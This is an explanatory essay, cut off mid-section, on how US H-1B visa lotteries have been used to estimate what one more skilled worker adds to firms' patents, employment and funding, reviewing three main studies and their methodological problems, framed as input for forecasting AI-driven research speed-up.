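# What visa lotteries show about the research value of one more AI researcher

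## How can a visa lottery measure what one more skilled worker is worth?

The H-1B is the main US temporary work visa for graduates in skilled jobs. An employer requests it for a named worker, and Congress caps the total number of new visas available to most companies each year. Companies have often requested far more than the cap allows, and the US government has then chosen among the requests by lottery. Luck therefore determined which of the firms seeking the same kind of worker at the same time got one. Economists have used these lotteries to measure what a skilled worker adds to a firm's patents, jobs, sales and profits. The answer also matters for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies now hand research tasks to AI systems, and estimating how much this speeds up research requires some figure for what an additional researcher contributes.

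The marginal value of a researcher is the extra output from adding one more to those already at work. It usually differs from the average. Suppose a firm has 100 researchers who produce 50 patents a year, or 0.5 each. If it hires one more and patents rise to 50.3, the marginal value is 0.3 patents a year, well below the average, perhaps because the most promising projects already had people on them. Elasticity is the percentage change in output for a 1 per cent change in an input. Here researchers rose by 1 per cent and patents by 0.6 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.6. Elasticities are easier to compare across firms than raw counts, since one more patent a year matters much more to a start-up than to a large chipmaker.

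### The trouble with comparing firms

Comparing firms that hire visa workers with firms that do not can't isolate that 0.3 in real data, because a firm that is growing fast and has inventions on the way is the kind of firm that looks abroad for engineers, and it would have patented more in any case. In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022) matched visa records to the tax filings of US firms. The firms that had ever employed an H-1B worker were larger, added more staff each year, patented more, earned higher profits and paid better. The visa holders may have caused some of that gap, but the comparison can't show how much.

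*Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2019) found that start-ups seeking H-1B workers went on to raise more money than other start-ups, but they had already raised more before they applied. The new workers cannot have caused that earlier difference. Statistical controls can adjust only for recorded characteristics, such as size or industry, and databases do not record which start-ups are about to grow quickly.

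The comparison requires a quasi-experiment, an event outside the firms' control that changes the supply of workers for some but not others. A lottery among firms that have all applied is among the cleanest examples in economics.

### The visa and its lotteries

H-1B jobs must require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 69 per cent of petitions subject to the cap in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, according to the Department of Homeland Security's regulation *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025). The visa lasts three years, and the employer can normally renew it for three more.

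To get a visa, the employer first files a Labor Condition Application with the Department of Labor, stating the job, the place and the salary. Filing is free and does not commit the firm to anything. The employer then sends a petition for one specific person to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs the programme. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) puts the fees for a petition at $2,000 to $10,000 before lawyers' bills. Because the petition names a person, the lottery determines only whether a firm gets the worker it has already chosen.

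The yearly cap is 65,000 new visas, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from a US institution. Universities, their affiliated nonprofits, and nonprofit and government research organisations are exempt from the cap and the lottery, so lottery results provide no direct evidence about academic laboratories.

Successful workers can start on 1 October, the first day of the federal fiscal year, which is why the lottery of April 2007 belongs to fiscal 2008. The form of the draw has changed several times:

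| Fiscal year of the visas | What entered the draw | Odds of selection | Records of losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, 2007 | Petitions that arrived on the day a cap filled | Very low to very high, depending on the draw | Yes |
| 2008 | All regular petitions from the first two days | 52.64% | No |
| 2009, 2014–2020 | All petitions from the opening days | Better for holders of US graduate degrees | No |
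| 2021–2026 | Online registrations | Between 25% and 46% of eligible entries | Yes |
| 2027 | Online registrations, weighted by wage level | 15% to 61%, as projected | Held by the government |

In 2005 and 2006, USCIS accepted petitions in the order they arrived until the places ran out. On the day the count passed the cap, it held a lottery among only that day's petitions. The regular places ran out on 10 August 2005 and 26 May 2006, and the advanced-degree places on 17 January 2006 and 26 July 2006. Nobody could know the day in advance, so firms could not inflate their requests. Doran and colleagues obtained the records of both winners and losers, covering 2,750 firms and 7,243 applications.

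The sample is small and rather lopsided. Nearly all applicants lost the regular draw for fiscal 2006, and nearly all won the one for fiscal 2007. The lottery also included only firms that applied on the last day. These firms tended to be larger and to have patented more than earlier applicants, and they asked for better-educated and better-paid workers.

On 2 and 3 April 2007, USCIS received 123,480 petitions for the 65,000 regular places, and it entered all of them in the lottery. This gave Mahajan and colleagues data on about 20,000 firms. The 20,000 advanced-degree places were not in the draw because petitions for them did not reach the limit until the end of the month. Doran and colleagues describe the same lottery as one for 85,000 places, which would put the odds of winning near 69 per cent instead of 53. The lower figure looks right, since Mahajan and colleagues could identify 64,723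 winning regular petitions.

In later full lotteries, both caps filled at once. According to Dimmock and colleagues, USCIS first drew for the 20,000 advanced-degree places, then put the losers into the draw for the other 65,000. People with US graduate degrees thus had two chances, as they still do now that the order is reversed. The files did not show who had been in which pool, so researchers could not tell which applicants had better odds. Dimmock and colleagues therefore compared firms in the same industry, city and year. In a related set of wage filings, those groupings accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in whether an applicant had a graduate degree, so the comparison removes most of the problem, but not all of it.

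Since 2020, employers have entered each worker through a short online registration, and only those with a selected entry go on to file a petition. Registration left usable records of the entries that lost, which Mahajan and colleagues used to study the 2020 draws. Registration also made entering easy. USCIS selected 188,400 of 758,994 eligible registrations for fiscal 2024, according to the agency's counts in WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*. More than half of the eligible registrations were for people entered by more than one employer. From the following season, the lottery counted each person once, regardless of how many employers had entered them.

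### Chance wins

Even in a fair lottery the number of visas a firm wins is not random, because firms that want more workers enter more often. Doran and colleagues remove that part by subtracting the number a firm should have expected. If it files *n* applications and each wins with probability *p*, it expects *pn* visas. If it actually wins *w*, its chance wins are

*u* = *w* − *pn*

A firm with four applications at 25 per cent odds expects one visa. If it wins two, it has one chance win, and if it wins none it has minus one. A giant with 400 applications and 100 wins has gained a hundred workers and no luck at all, so its score is zero. The researchers then estimate

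*Y* = β₀ + β₁*u* + error

where *Y* is some later outcome, such as the firm's patents or its headcount. The slope β₁ is the change in that outcome that goes with one unexpected visa. Luck has no connection with a firm's growth plans, so β₁ measures an effect of winning, at least on average over many firms.

Luck changes the number of visas a company wins by only a modest amount. In the lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007, the standard deviation of chance wins was 0.33 of a visa. Researchers therefore have to detect the effect of roughly a third of a worker on a company, which partly explains why precise estimates are hard to get.

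Other studies use the win rate, the share of a firm's applications that the lottery selected. The firm with two wins from four applications has a win rate of 50 per cent. An estimate based on win rates compares a firm that won every application with one that won none. That difference is one visa for a firm that applied once and ten visas for a firm that applied ten times, so the estimate must be converted to give the value of one worker. Large applicants also contribute little to the estimate, because a firm with many applications tends to have a win rate near the official odds. Most of the useful variation comes from firms that applied for one worker.

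Winning the lottery doesn't guarantee a visa, because USCIS can refuse a selected petition and the firm can withdraw it. The average effect of winning therefore includes wins that produced no visa. Dividing that effect by the share of wins that lead to approval gives the effect of an approved visa. For example, if ten chance wins lead to eight approved visas and each win adds an average of 0.2 patents, each approved visa adds 0.25. This assumes that winning matters only through the approval. Comparing approved firms directly with refused ones would be simpler, but it would lose the benefit of the lottery's randomness because USCIS doesn't refuse petitions at random. A legislator considering raising the cap may well want the effect of winning, but the effect of an approved visa is closer to what one more worker is worth.

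It is closer, but it may still not be the value of one *more* worker, because a firm that loses the lottery can hire an American, or a foreign graduate whose student visa allows a period of work. Crowd-out is the loss of other workers the firm would otherwise have employed. Doran and colleagues measure it by taking the effect of a visa on total headcount and subtracting one for the visa holder. If a firm would have had 50 staff without the visa and has 51 with it, the result is zero, meaning no crowd-out. If it has 50 either way, the result is −1, which is full crowd-out. If it has 52 with the visa, the result is 1, meaning the visa led to another hire. The result can also fall below −1, for instance if the visa holder works unusually long hours.

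The meaning of a lottery result depends on the amount of crowd-out. Under full crowd-out, the lottery measures the difference between the person the firm picked and its next choice, because the number of researchers doesn't change. A finding of no extra patents would then be compatible with researchers being very valuable. The lottery studies disagree about how large crowd-out is.

### The missing losers

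Between the 2007 draw and the start of registration, USCIS returned losing petitions without recording them. Researchers can count a firm's wins in those years but not its attempts, so they can't calculate its win rate directly. The closest substitute is the Labor Department's record of the free applications that firms file before petitioning, but many firms file one and never petition. Doran and colleagues estimate that there were about 1.63 applications for every petition in the 2007 lottery. Mahajan and colleagues kept only the applications that seemed likely to lead to a lottery entry and still counted 182,951, when the true number was 123,480. Their count implies a win rate of 30 per cent, but the actual rate was 53 per cent.

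Random overcounting would mostly blur the results. It would be worse if overcounting were related to how well firms are doing. Suppose a company files for one engineer in early March, loses its main customer two weeks later and never sends the petition. The data would show one attempt, no wins and then a bad year, just as they would for a company that lost the lottery and suffered for lack of an engineer. With enough such companies in the sample, winning will seem to help even if it does nothing. Large firms with their own lawyers may also routinely file spare applications, in which case a low win rate would partly reflect firm size.

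To measure win rates more accurately, Mahajan and colleagues kept only filings from 1 March to 3 April with suitable start dates, subtracted those for renewals and other petitions outside the lottery, and dropped firms whose results were too unlikely to be due to chance. For example, a firm with seven genuine applications would lose all seven about once in 190 times, so they dropped firms with seven filings and no wins. This brought the overall share of wins to 46 per cent, much nearer the true rate. Comparing each firm with its own past controls for fixed habits such as making spare filings, and firms' win rates showed no relation to their growth before the lottery.

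However, the filter cannot catch the company that lost its customer, because one filing with no win is an ordinary result, and 55 per cent of the remaining employers had filed only once. It also removed about 5 per cent of employers, which accounted for 35 per cent of the wins. The remaining sample therefore excludes most of the programme's heaviest users and mainly represents small applicants. The best reassurance is that the results broadly agree with those from the 2020 lotteries, where the true losers are on record.

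Dimmock and colleagues calculated start-ups' lottery win rates by dividing approved visas by Labor Department filings from February and March. They tested their rule for selecting new-job filings on 2017 data, which state whether a filing was for a new job. Only 5.9 per cent of the February filings it selected, and 10.5 per cent of the March ones, were not for new jobs. The check did not show whether firms went on to petition, but the average win rate of 55 per cent is close to the official 56.6 per cent, so probably few start-ups dropped out. Because the method counts approvals, it treats a petition that won the lottery but was then refused as a loss.

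### Selection by wage

The DHS rule that took effect on 27 February 2026 ended the equal-odds lottery. Each worker now gets between one entry, for a level I wage offer, and four, for a level IV offer. The four wage levels are set separately for each occupation and area, with level III at the local median. DHS projected odds of 15.29, 30.58, 45.87 and 61.16 per cent for levels I to IV, compared with 29.59 per cent for everyone under an equal draw.

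USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Initial Registration Selection Process Completed* (2026) announced that the first such selection was complete on 31 March 2026, and Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026) reported in July that the cap was full and there would be no second draw. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国H-1B新政* (2026), registrations fell from 344,000 to 212,000, the overall odds of selection rose to nearly 40 per cent, and 17.7 per cent of winners were at level I. That level had supplied about 28 per cent of petitions in earlier years. It is hard to say how much of the fall in registrations came from the weighting, because a $100,000 fee on some petitions was introduced a few months earlier.

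Chance still decides who wins among workers at the same wage level, so the method still works, but a firm's expected number of visas now depends on its workers' wage levels. On the projected odds, a firm that enters one worker at level I and one at level IV can expect 0.76 visas, while a firm that enters two at level I can expect 0.31. If each wins one visa, the first has won 0.24 more than expected and the second 0.69 more. A study that applied the flat 29.59 per cent to every worker would put both firms at 0.41 and so count the better-paying firm's advantage as luck. Since such firms probably differ in other ways too, this would bring back the bias that the lottery was supposed to remove.

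To avoid this, researchers will need the wage level of every entry, including the losing ones. Registrations now include that information, but when a commenter asked DHS during the rulemaking to publish its petition and registration data, the department declined to release individual records. Employers can also raise an offer to gain entries, so the mix of firms at each wage level will shift from year to year. And the winners will be better paid and presumably more senior than those of the old lotteries, so future estimates will apply to a somewhat different kind of worker.

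## Do firms that win visas patent more?

The two main lottery studies of patenting disagree. Doran and colleagues studied firms that applied on the day a cap filled and found that winners patented no more than losers. Dimmock and colleagues studied start-ups with outside investors in four full lotteries and found that winners patented more. The disagreement is smaller than the headline numbers suggest, mostly because Doran and colleagues' result is much less precise than it looks.

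### Ordinary firms on the last day

The median firm in the study by Doran and colleagues had 31 employees, but a few very large firms raised the average to nearly 1,900. More than half of the firms were in professional, scientific and technical services. The researchers matched the firms by name to US patents and removed false matches by hand. They counted patents that the firms applied for from the calendar year of the lottery to eight years later, provided the patent office had granted them by 2013.

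The clearest evidence comes from small firms, where one more worker is a large change. At firms with ten or fewer employees, winning one visa by chance raised patenting by an estimated 0.026 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, ran from -0.42 to 0.47 per cent. The estimate was 0.18 per cent for firms with up to 30 employees and -0.89 per cent for the whole sample, and both intervals included zero. Counting citations instead of patents made no difference, nor did restricting the sample to the lotteries for workers with US advanced degrees.

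Winners also claimed no more of the federal tax credit for research and experimentation, a rough measure of research and development spending. At the smallest firms, the share claiming the credit fell by 1.1 percentage points for each lottery win due to chance, with an interval from -2.5 to 0.41.

The upper limit of 0.47 per cent is not really a percentage, though it would leave almost no room for an effect if it were.

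### What 0.47 per cent means when most firms have no patents

Economists usually get percentage effects by taking the logarithm of the outcome, and zero has no logarithm. Doran and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

IHS(*Y*) = ln(*Y* + √(1 + *Y*²))

The inverse hyperbolic sine of *Y* is zero when *Y* is zero and behaves like a logarithm when *Y* is large. When a firm goes from 10 patents to 11, it rises by 0.095, close to the actual increase of 10 per cent. When a firm goes from no patents to one, it rises by 0.88, but that change can't be expressed as a percentage because the firm started from zero. Almost all the small firms in the lottery had no patents in almost all years, so the estimate depends mainly on changes of this second kind.

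In *Logs with zeros?* (2022), Chen and Roth show that when a treatment changes the share of outcomes that are non-zero, its estimated effect on a log-like transformation of the outcome depends on the outcome's unit of measurement. Multiplying the outcome by *a* shifts the estimate by about log(*a*) times the change in that share, so the estimate can't be read as a percentage effect.

For example, with the tax credit measured in dollars, the effect of a chance win on the transformed credit at the smallest firms was -0.12, with an upper limit of 0.041 that Doran and colleagues interpret as 4.1 per cent. If the same credits were measured in thousands of dollars, the formula in *Logs with zeros?* would give an effect of about -0.04. The share of firms claiming the credit is easier to interpret. Only 1.3 per cent of these firms claimed it in a given year, so the upper limit on the effect, 0.41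 percentage points, would be a rise of nearly a third.

At the upper end of the interval, each extra visa at a firm with ten or fewer employees raises the transformed patent outcome by an average of 0.0047, which adds up to 4.7 over 1,000 visas. A firm that goes from no patents to one adds 0.88, so 4.7 is equivalent to about 5.3 more patents a year. The sample mean is 0.023 patents per firm per year, so 1,000 such firms would normally get 23, and the increase is about 23 per cent. The lower end of the interval is a fall of about 21 per cent. If some of the gain came from firms that already had patents, the same 0.0047 would mean more than 5.3 extra patents.

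A 2015 draft by Doran and colleagues gave the upper limit as 0.47 per cent "on a base mean of only 0.0098 patents per year". The draft's figure seems to be the average of the transformed outcome, which is 0.010 in the 2022 tables, rather than the average number of patents, which is 0.023. Relative to the transformed average, the upper limit is an increase of nearly half. The data from the smallest firms are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate fall in patenting to an increase of a quarter or more.

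The nine-year window also matters, because a worker who leaves when the three-year visa ends adds nothing to the count in later years. If the whole effect fell within the three visa years, the upper limit would be about 0.016 patents a year during that time, or roughly 70 per cent of the mean. Patents filed near the end of the window are also mostly missing, because approval takes about two years on average and the records stop in 2013. The missing patents lower both the mean and the effect, so comparing them is still reasonably fair.

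Doran and colleagues are right that the gain is small in absolute terms. Even at the upper limit, these firms would need about 20 extra visas to get one extra patent over nine years. That is useful for a debate about visas, but it is weaker evidence about the value of a researcher, because most of the small firms in the sample weren't doing the kind of research that leads to patents.

Doran and colleagues also used a negative binomial regression, which models the number of patents directly and can handle zeros. At the smallest firms it gave -0.0044, with an interval from -0.0108 to 0.0021, which they again interpret as percentages, from a fall of 1.08 per cent to a rise of 0.21 per cent. That can hardly be right, because about a quarter of the entries came from firms of this size, which implies something like 160 patents over the whole period, too few for any method to measure a proportional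 change to within 1 per cent. The figures are more likely changes in the number of patents per year. On that assumption, the upper limit is a rise of about 9 per cent of the mean and the lower limit is a fall of nearly half. This would be the strongest evidence in the study against a large gain at small firms, though it depends on a statistical model of a very lopsided distribution.

Firms that already had a patent before the lottery are the more interesting group for research, but the lottery result for them is imprecise. The estimate was -0.057, with an interval from -0.30 to 0.19. These numbers are closer to percentage changes for firms that patent regularly, so one extra visa might have cut their patenting by a quarter or raised it by a fifth.

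### The workers who lost out

The best-supported finding in this study is that firms that won a visa by chance employed fewer *other* workers. At firms with ten or fewer employees, the reduction in the first year was 1.52 workers, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.15. It was 1.36 at firms with up to 30 employees and 2.05 across the whole sample. These estimates describe the median firm. After trimming extreme values, the average reduction was about 2.1 at both groups of small firms. The average for the full sample was too imprecise to use, with an interval from a loss of 66 workers to a gain of 41.

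The median could miss a few firms that grew very fast after winning, so Doran and colleagues tested whether winning changed a firm's chance of being in the top 5 per cent for growth. They found no significant effect.

A crowd-out of 1.5 means that, oddly, a winning firm ended up with half a person fewer than a losing one. The data can't rule out a one-for-one swap, which seems the more natural interpretation. Doran and colleagues also suggest that visa holders may work longer hours, perhaps because they need their employer's support for a new visa or permanent residence. They considered whether one full-time visa holder might replace several part-timers, but that should have raised pay per employee, which fell. Some of the displaced workers were probably foreigners. Winning firms were also less likely to hire contractors.

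With crowd-out this large, a patent effect near zero means only that the visa holder and the person the firm would otherwise have employed were about equally inventive. But Mahajan and colleagues, using census records of the 2007 lottery, found no job losses among US-born graduates at winning firms.

Small firms that won visas had lower pay and higher profits, as one would expect if visa workers were cheaper. At the smallest firms, payroll per employee was $4,861 a year lower for each chance win, in 2014 dollars, with an interval from $168 to $9,553. Profits at firms with up to 30 employees were $11,469 higher, on a median of $43,301, and the interval started at $201. The pay estimate is hard to accept. The median firm in this group had six employees, so $4,861 each comes to about $29,000 a year, while the typical payroll cost of one employee there was less than $39,000. The law requires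 employers to pay visa holders at least the going wage for the job, so one cheap hire could not save that much. A true effect near the bottom of the interval is much easier to believe. Across firms of all sizes, the pay effect was close to zero, and Doran and colleagues call the pay and profit results speculative.

### Four other ways to ask the question

According to the 2015 draft, applications in the cap-day lotteries equalled only 4.3 per cent of the capped visa total for the two years. To see whether the results held more widely, Doran and colleagues added four designs that rely less on chance. The table shows the results from these designs and the original lottery for firms with ten or fewer employees.

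| Design | Firms compared | Other workers lost per visa | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap-day lotteries, fiscal 2006 and 2007 | Winners and losers of the same draws | 1.5 | No clear change |
| Date of application | Firms that applied shortly before a cap filled, and firms that applied on the day | 1.5 | No clear change |
| Full lottery, fiscal 2008 | Winners, and a stand-in group for the unrecorded losers | 0.8 | Very small fall |
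| Cut in the national cap after 2003 | Firms that had relied heavily on H-1B workers, and firms that had relied on them less | 1.2 | No clear change |
| Changes within firms, 2003 to 2008 | The same firm in years with more and fewer new visas | 0.8 | Very small rise |

All five designs give evidence of crowd-out, and it is hard to see how a single flaw could explain all five results. But for patents, the extra designs add less evidence than their number suggests.

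The comparison by date sets firms that applied a few days early, and were nearly certain of a visa, against firms that applied on the last day, and were not. Its interval for patents at the smallest firms is about seven times as wide as the lottery's. It also assumes that early and last-day applicants were otherwise alike after allowing for a smooth trend over time, but in the broader sample they differed in size and past patenting.

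The full lottery for fiscal 2008 gave very narrow intervals, even for firms that already patented. But because losers weren't recorded, Doran and colleagues had to count attempts from Labor Department filings, which overstate them. Suppose a large company makes 300 filings, petitions for 150 of those workers and wins 80 visas. If the odds were, say, 40 per cent per filing, it would be expected to win 120, so the data would show it 40 visas short even though its luck was ordinary. Errors that large can hide real differences in luck among small firms, and one visa more or less wouldn't noticeably change a very large company's patent count anyway. Dimmock and colleagues add that the count covered only filings from March and April. Among start-ups in 2017, 32 per cent of the filings for new jobs came in February and 0.5 per cent in April.

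The cap fell from 195,000 visas in 2003 to 65,000 in 2004. To study that change, the researchers counted patents in the same year as the visas, which is very early for a new employee to have invented something. The result also depends on the controls. Doran and colleagues find a positive effect on patents in the same data when they don't allow for different trends among firms that started with different amounts of patenting. They think this difference in controls may explain why earlier work found gains.

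The last design compares each firm with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms. But a firm may hire from abroad in the years when it is doing well, which would tend to push the estimates up. The effect on patents was still tiny.

### Start-ups that raised money

Dimmock and colleagues started from Crunchbase, a database of young companies and their investors, and kept private firms that had already raised outside money and had sought at least one H-1B worker for fiscal 2008, 2009, 2014 or 2015. That left 1,866 firms and 2,570 observations, since some firms applied in more than one year. The average firm had raised $40 million, and 58 per cent of the observations involved a single worker. About half the firms were in California, and nearly a third obtained at least one patent from applications made in the three years after the lottery. That share would be very high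 for the small firms in the other study.

They regressed each outcome on the firm's win rate, comparing firms in the same industry, city and year, with controls for earlier funding, earlier patents, the number of applications and the salary on offer. The results are usually quoted for a rise of one standard deviation in the win rate, which is 0.44, or a bit less than half the distance between losing everything and winning everything. The figures changed somewhat between the draft of October 2019 and the revision of March 2021, written for the journal that published the paper the following year:

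| Outcome | 2019 draft | 2021 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, over three years | 4.8% more | 5.8% more |
| Citations to those patents, adjusted for field and year | 4.0% more | 3.9% more |
| Chance of further outside funding, over three years | 4.3 points higher | 4.3 points higher |
| Chance of a stock-market listing | 1.5 points higher over five years | 0.9 points higher over three years |
| Chance of a listing or a sale for at least $25 million | 2.9 points higher over five years | 1.4 points higher over three years |

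The patent estimate is the same in the draft and the revision. Going from losing every lottery entry to winning every one raises the logarithm of one plus the number of patents by 0.11. Multiplying by 0.44 gives the draft's 4.8 per cent, which is a change in *one plus* the number of patents. At the sample average of 5.4 patents, that is a rise of about 5.8 per cent in patents. The evidence on listings is weaker in the revision. The five-year results were significant at the 5 per cent level or better, but the revision keeps only the three-year window, where the results are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The published abstract still reports gains in funding, successful exits, patents and citations. The draft also found a slight rise in citations per patent, but in the revision that effect is about zero, so winners got more patents of much the same quality.

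Two thirds of these observations have no patents, so the 5.8 per cent can't be read as a true percentage change either. When a start-up goes from no patents to one, the outcome rises by 0.69. Among firms that applied for just one worker, the estimate was 0.09, which is equivalent to about 13 in every 100 winners getting a first patent they would otherwise have missed. That estimate is only just statistically significant at the 10 per cent level.

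The revision also reports a Poisson regression, which estimates the proportional change in the average number of patents and can include firms with none. It estimates that winning every lottery instead of none raises a firm's patents by about 68 per cent, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in the win rate raises them by about 26 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent under the first method. Both methods use the same firms and lotteries, but the first gives a lot of weight to start-ups that go from no patents to one, while Poisson gives more to those with many patents. Less than 1 per cent of the firms hold half of all the patents in the sample, so an increase at a handful of them could produce the 68 per cent. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than either estimate of its size.

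### Did the start-ups really lose a lottery?

The whole study depends on an estimated win rate. Dimmock and colleagues found that earlier funding, earlier patents and the other firm characteristics, taken together, didn't predict it. Winners and losers had similar patent records over the one, two and three years before the lottery.

That doesn't exclude firms that made a filing, ran into trouble and never petitioned. The measured win rate is close to the official one, which suggests that there were few of them, but start-ups may have had better odds than most applicants because they hire many US graduates. If 60 per cent of start-ups' petitions would have been selected, and about 58 per cent both selected and approved, a measured win rate of 55 per cent would mean that around 5 filings in 100 never became petitions. Those 5 would be counted among the 45 apparent losses. If none of those firms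 ever raised money again, and winning had no effect, losers would appear to raise money about 5 points less often than winners. The actual gap was about 8 points, with 40.6 per cent of losers raising money against 48.9 per cent of winners. Even this deliberately extreme case wouldn't explain the whole gap, though it would explain a worrying amount of it.

Education is a less obvious problem, and it is worst for fiscal 2008, when petitions under the advanced-degree quota didn't go into the draw. A start-up hiring someone with an American master's degree or doctorate could therefore get the visa without going through the draw, so its win rate would partly reflect whom it chose to hire. Such firms might well patent more. The patent effect is also largest in the two earlier years, 2008 and 2009, at 0.26 compared with 0.11 overall.

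Comparing firms within the same industry, city and year should help. Those groupings account for 73 per cent of the variation in graduate degrees, but that figure overstates how well the method works. There are 1,272 groups for 2,570 observations, so many groups contain only one or two firms, and groups that small will appear to explain much of the variation in any variable. In the 2019 draft, the same groupings and the controls account for 51 per cent of the variation in the win rate, which is supposed to be random. More reassuringly, higher salaries went with slightly lower win rates before the groupings were added. If the win rate mainly reflected which firms applied for people with advanced degrees, one would expect the opposite.

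The earlier effects may also look larger than the later ones because patents from the lotteries of fiscal 2014 and 2015 had less time to get through the patent office before the data ended in May 2018.

Winners were already ahead by 0.071 after one year, against 0.11 after three. This is a little surprising, because a new employee doesn't often invent something and get an application filed within twelve months. Some of these people may already have worked at the firm on student visas, in which case losing the lottery would have meant losing somebody in the middle of a project. The jump from the year before the lottery to the year after isn't statistically significant, though.

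Dimmock and colleagues looked for the visa workers themselves in the patents. They used software that guesses nationality from names to find inventors who were new to a firm's patents and had names that were probably Indian or Chinese, since most H-1B holders come from those two countries. Winning firms had more of these inventors. The result would be more convincing with a comparison group, because a firm that patents more for any reason will list more new inventors of every background, and the paper doesn't report the same test for other names.

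Part of the gain may also come from later hires. Firms with a one-standard-deviation higher win rate filed 10.8 per cent more H-1B applications over the three years after the lottery, perhaps because a good experience with one foreign engineer led them to seek others, or because new funding paid for them. The patent estimate therefore includes both the effect of the visa itself and the effects of any later hires it led to. Among firms that applied for a single worker, the rise in later applications was small and not significant, and the patent effect was only slightly lower.

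### Why the answers differ

Dimmock and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the kind of firm studied, which is probably the largest part of the explanation. A start-up with venture capital usually has a product to invent, and one engineer can be a large share of the team. Many of the firms in the cap-day lotteries sold services and would have had nothing to patent whoever they hired. The direct evidence for this explanation is limited. When Doran and colleagues looked only at firms that had patented before, their lottery estimate was negative. But its interval, from -0.30 to 0.19, easily includes the 0.11 found for start-ups, which has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.20. The two outcomes aren't identical, since one is a yearly figure and the other a three-year total, but the results don't contradict each other.

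The jobs probably differed as well. Most H-1B petitions in the mid-2000s were for systems analysis and programming. Doran and colleagues compared the pay in those petitions with typical pay in each state and found that it was closest to that of support specialists, technicians and system administrators, and well below that of software engineers. They conclude that few of these workers can have been doing creative work. Pay is an imperfect guide to the work someone does, particularly if employers underpay visa holders, as Doran and colleagues suspect. Among the start-ups, winning raised the chance of further funding about five times as much at firms that offered high salaries relative to the official going wage for the job as at firms that offered low ones, where the effect was not distinguishable from zero. This comparison covers only funding, but it fits the idea that the lotteries included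 two different sorts of hire.

The difference between the two studies' results is also hard to explain by a first foreign engineer mattering more than a fifth, because the firms in both asked for nearly the same number of workers, 2.4 on average in one and 2.5 in the other. Some cap-day applicants may have won visas earlier in the season, which would make the lottery visa an addition, but about three quarters of applicants around the cap dates had sent in all their petitions of a given type on a single day. Winning at least one visa also predicts start-ups' patents slightly worse than the share won does, when it should predict them better if only the first visa counted.

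The year of the lottery can't explain much either, since the draws of May 2006 and April 2007 were less than a year apart. But the two draws had different applicants. Dimmock and colleagues argue that a firm that badly needed an engineer would have applied in April rather than wait until the cap was about to fill, so last-day applications were for less important hires. That is reasonable, but the last-day petitions were for better-educated and better-paid workers than the earlier ones. The two regular cap-day draws also had lopsided odds, 4 per cent in one and 98 per cent in the other, so the first had few winners to compare with losers and the second had few losers to compare with winners.

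The start-up study can't measure crowd-out because it has no data on total employment. A winning start-up may have had one more engineer than a losing one, or just a better engineer. If start-ups replaced lost candidates as readily as the firms in the tax records did, 0.11 is the value of getting the preferred candidate over the next choice, and the value of one more researcher would be higher. If they left the job empty, 0.11 is closer to the full value of the hire. The losing start-ups did not apply for more visas the following year to make up for the loss, but they may have hired domestically, which the patent records can't show.

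## What happens to jobs, sales, products and wages at firms that win?

Payroll records, unlike patent records, can show whether a firm that lost the lottery hired somebody else. Mahajan and colleagues linked about 20,000 firms from the April 2007 lottery to Census Bureau data on sales, payroll and closures from 2002 to 2011. About 13,500 of those firms had sites in the 25 states whose employee records the researchers could access. These records include every employee's earnings, country of birth and education but not occupation, so the researchers couldn't distinguish engineers from accountants.

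The researchers followed each firm over time and checked whether firms with higher win rates did better after the lottery, adjusting for industry and size. The adjustments matter because a severe recession began within months. A gap in employment opened in the last quarter of 2007, when the new visa holders could start work, and it was still there in 2011.

### Jobs per win

Mahajan and colleagues used the win rate to predict how many visas a firm would win through luck and then estimated how employment changed with the predicted number. The table gives the change in the number of workers per win, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

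| Staff before the lottery | All workers | Immigrant graduates | Native graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.83 (-0.05 to 1.70) | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.44) | 0.10 (-0.09 to 0.29) | 0.44 (-0.20 to 1.08) |
| Up to 10 | 1.01 (0.35 to 1.66) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.70) | 0.18 (0.00 to 0.35) | 0.37 (0.08 to 0.66) |
| 10 to 100 | 0.20 (-0.37 to 0.77) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.27) | 0.04 (-0.14 to 0.22) | -0.01 (-0.36 to 0.34) |

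The total of 0.83 is uncertain, since its interval just includes zero. The rise in immigrant graduates is much more certain. Any loss of native graduates was also small, since the lower limit is a loss of about one for every eleven wins.

The figures for all firms mostly reflect very small ones, because the researchers divided both jobs and visas by each firm's headcount before the lottery. One visa therefore counts for far more at a firm of five than at a firm of 80. At firms with 100 staff or more, winning made no visible difference to employment, although those estimates are imprecise.

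Firms that paid more also gained more from winning. A firm that paid average wages grew by 6.4 per cent if it won all its applications. A firm whose wages were one standard deviation higher grew by a further 10.8 per cent and also hired more native graduates. Among the start-ups in the previous section, the funding gain also came mainly from firms that offered high salaries.

More than half of the 0.83 consists of non-graduates, which is surprising because the visa requires a degree. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that an extra graduate lets a firm expand and hire the people who support graduate work. Mislabelling could also explain it, because the Census Bureau estimates many workers' education statistically, and a visa holder wrongly recorded as a non-graduate would be counted in the last column. But the percentage gain for all immigrants is similar to the gain for immigrant graduates,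 which counts against mislabelling on a large scale.

### Why a win adds only 0.3 of an immigrant graduate

Each win allowed a firm to hire one particular foreign graduate, but in the data 100 wins added only about 30 immigrant graduates. Part of the shortfall comes from people who never arrived. In the 2020 lotteries, only about 75 per cent of the selected applications ended in an approved visa petition. Some approved workers then fail the State Department's checks or take a job elsewhere. In another visa programme, about 80 per cent of approvals turn into visas, according to government reports. If both rates had applied in 2007, 100 wins would have brought in about 60 workers, which is still twice the number in the data.

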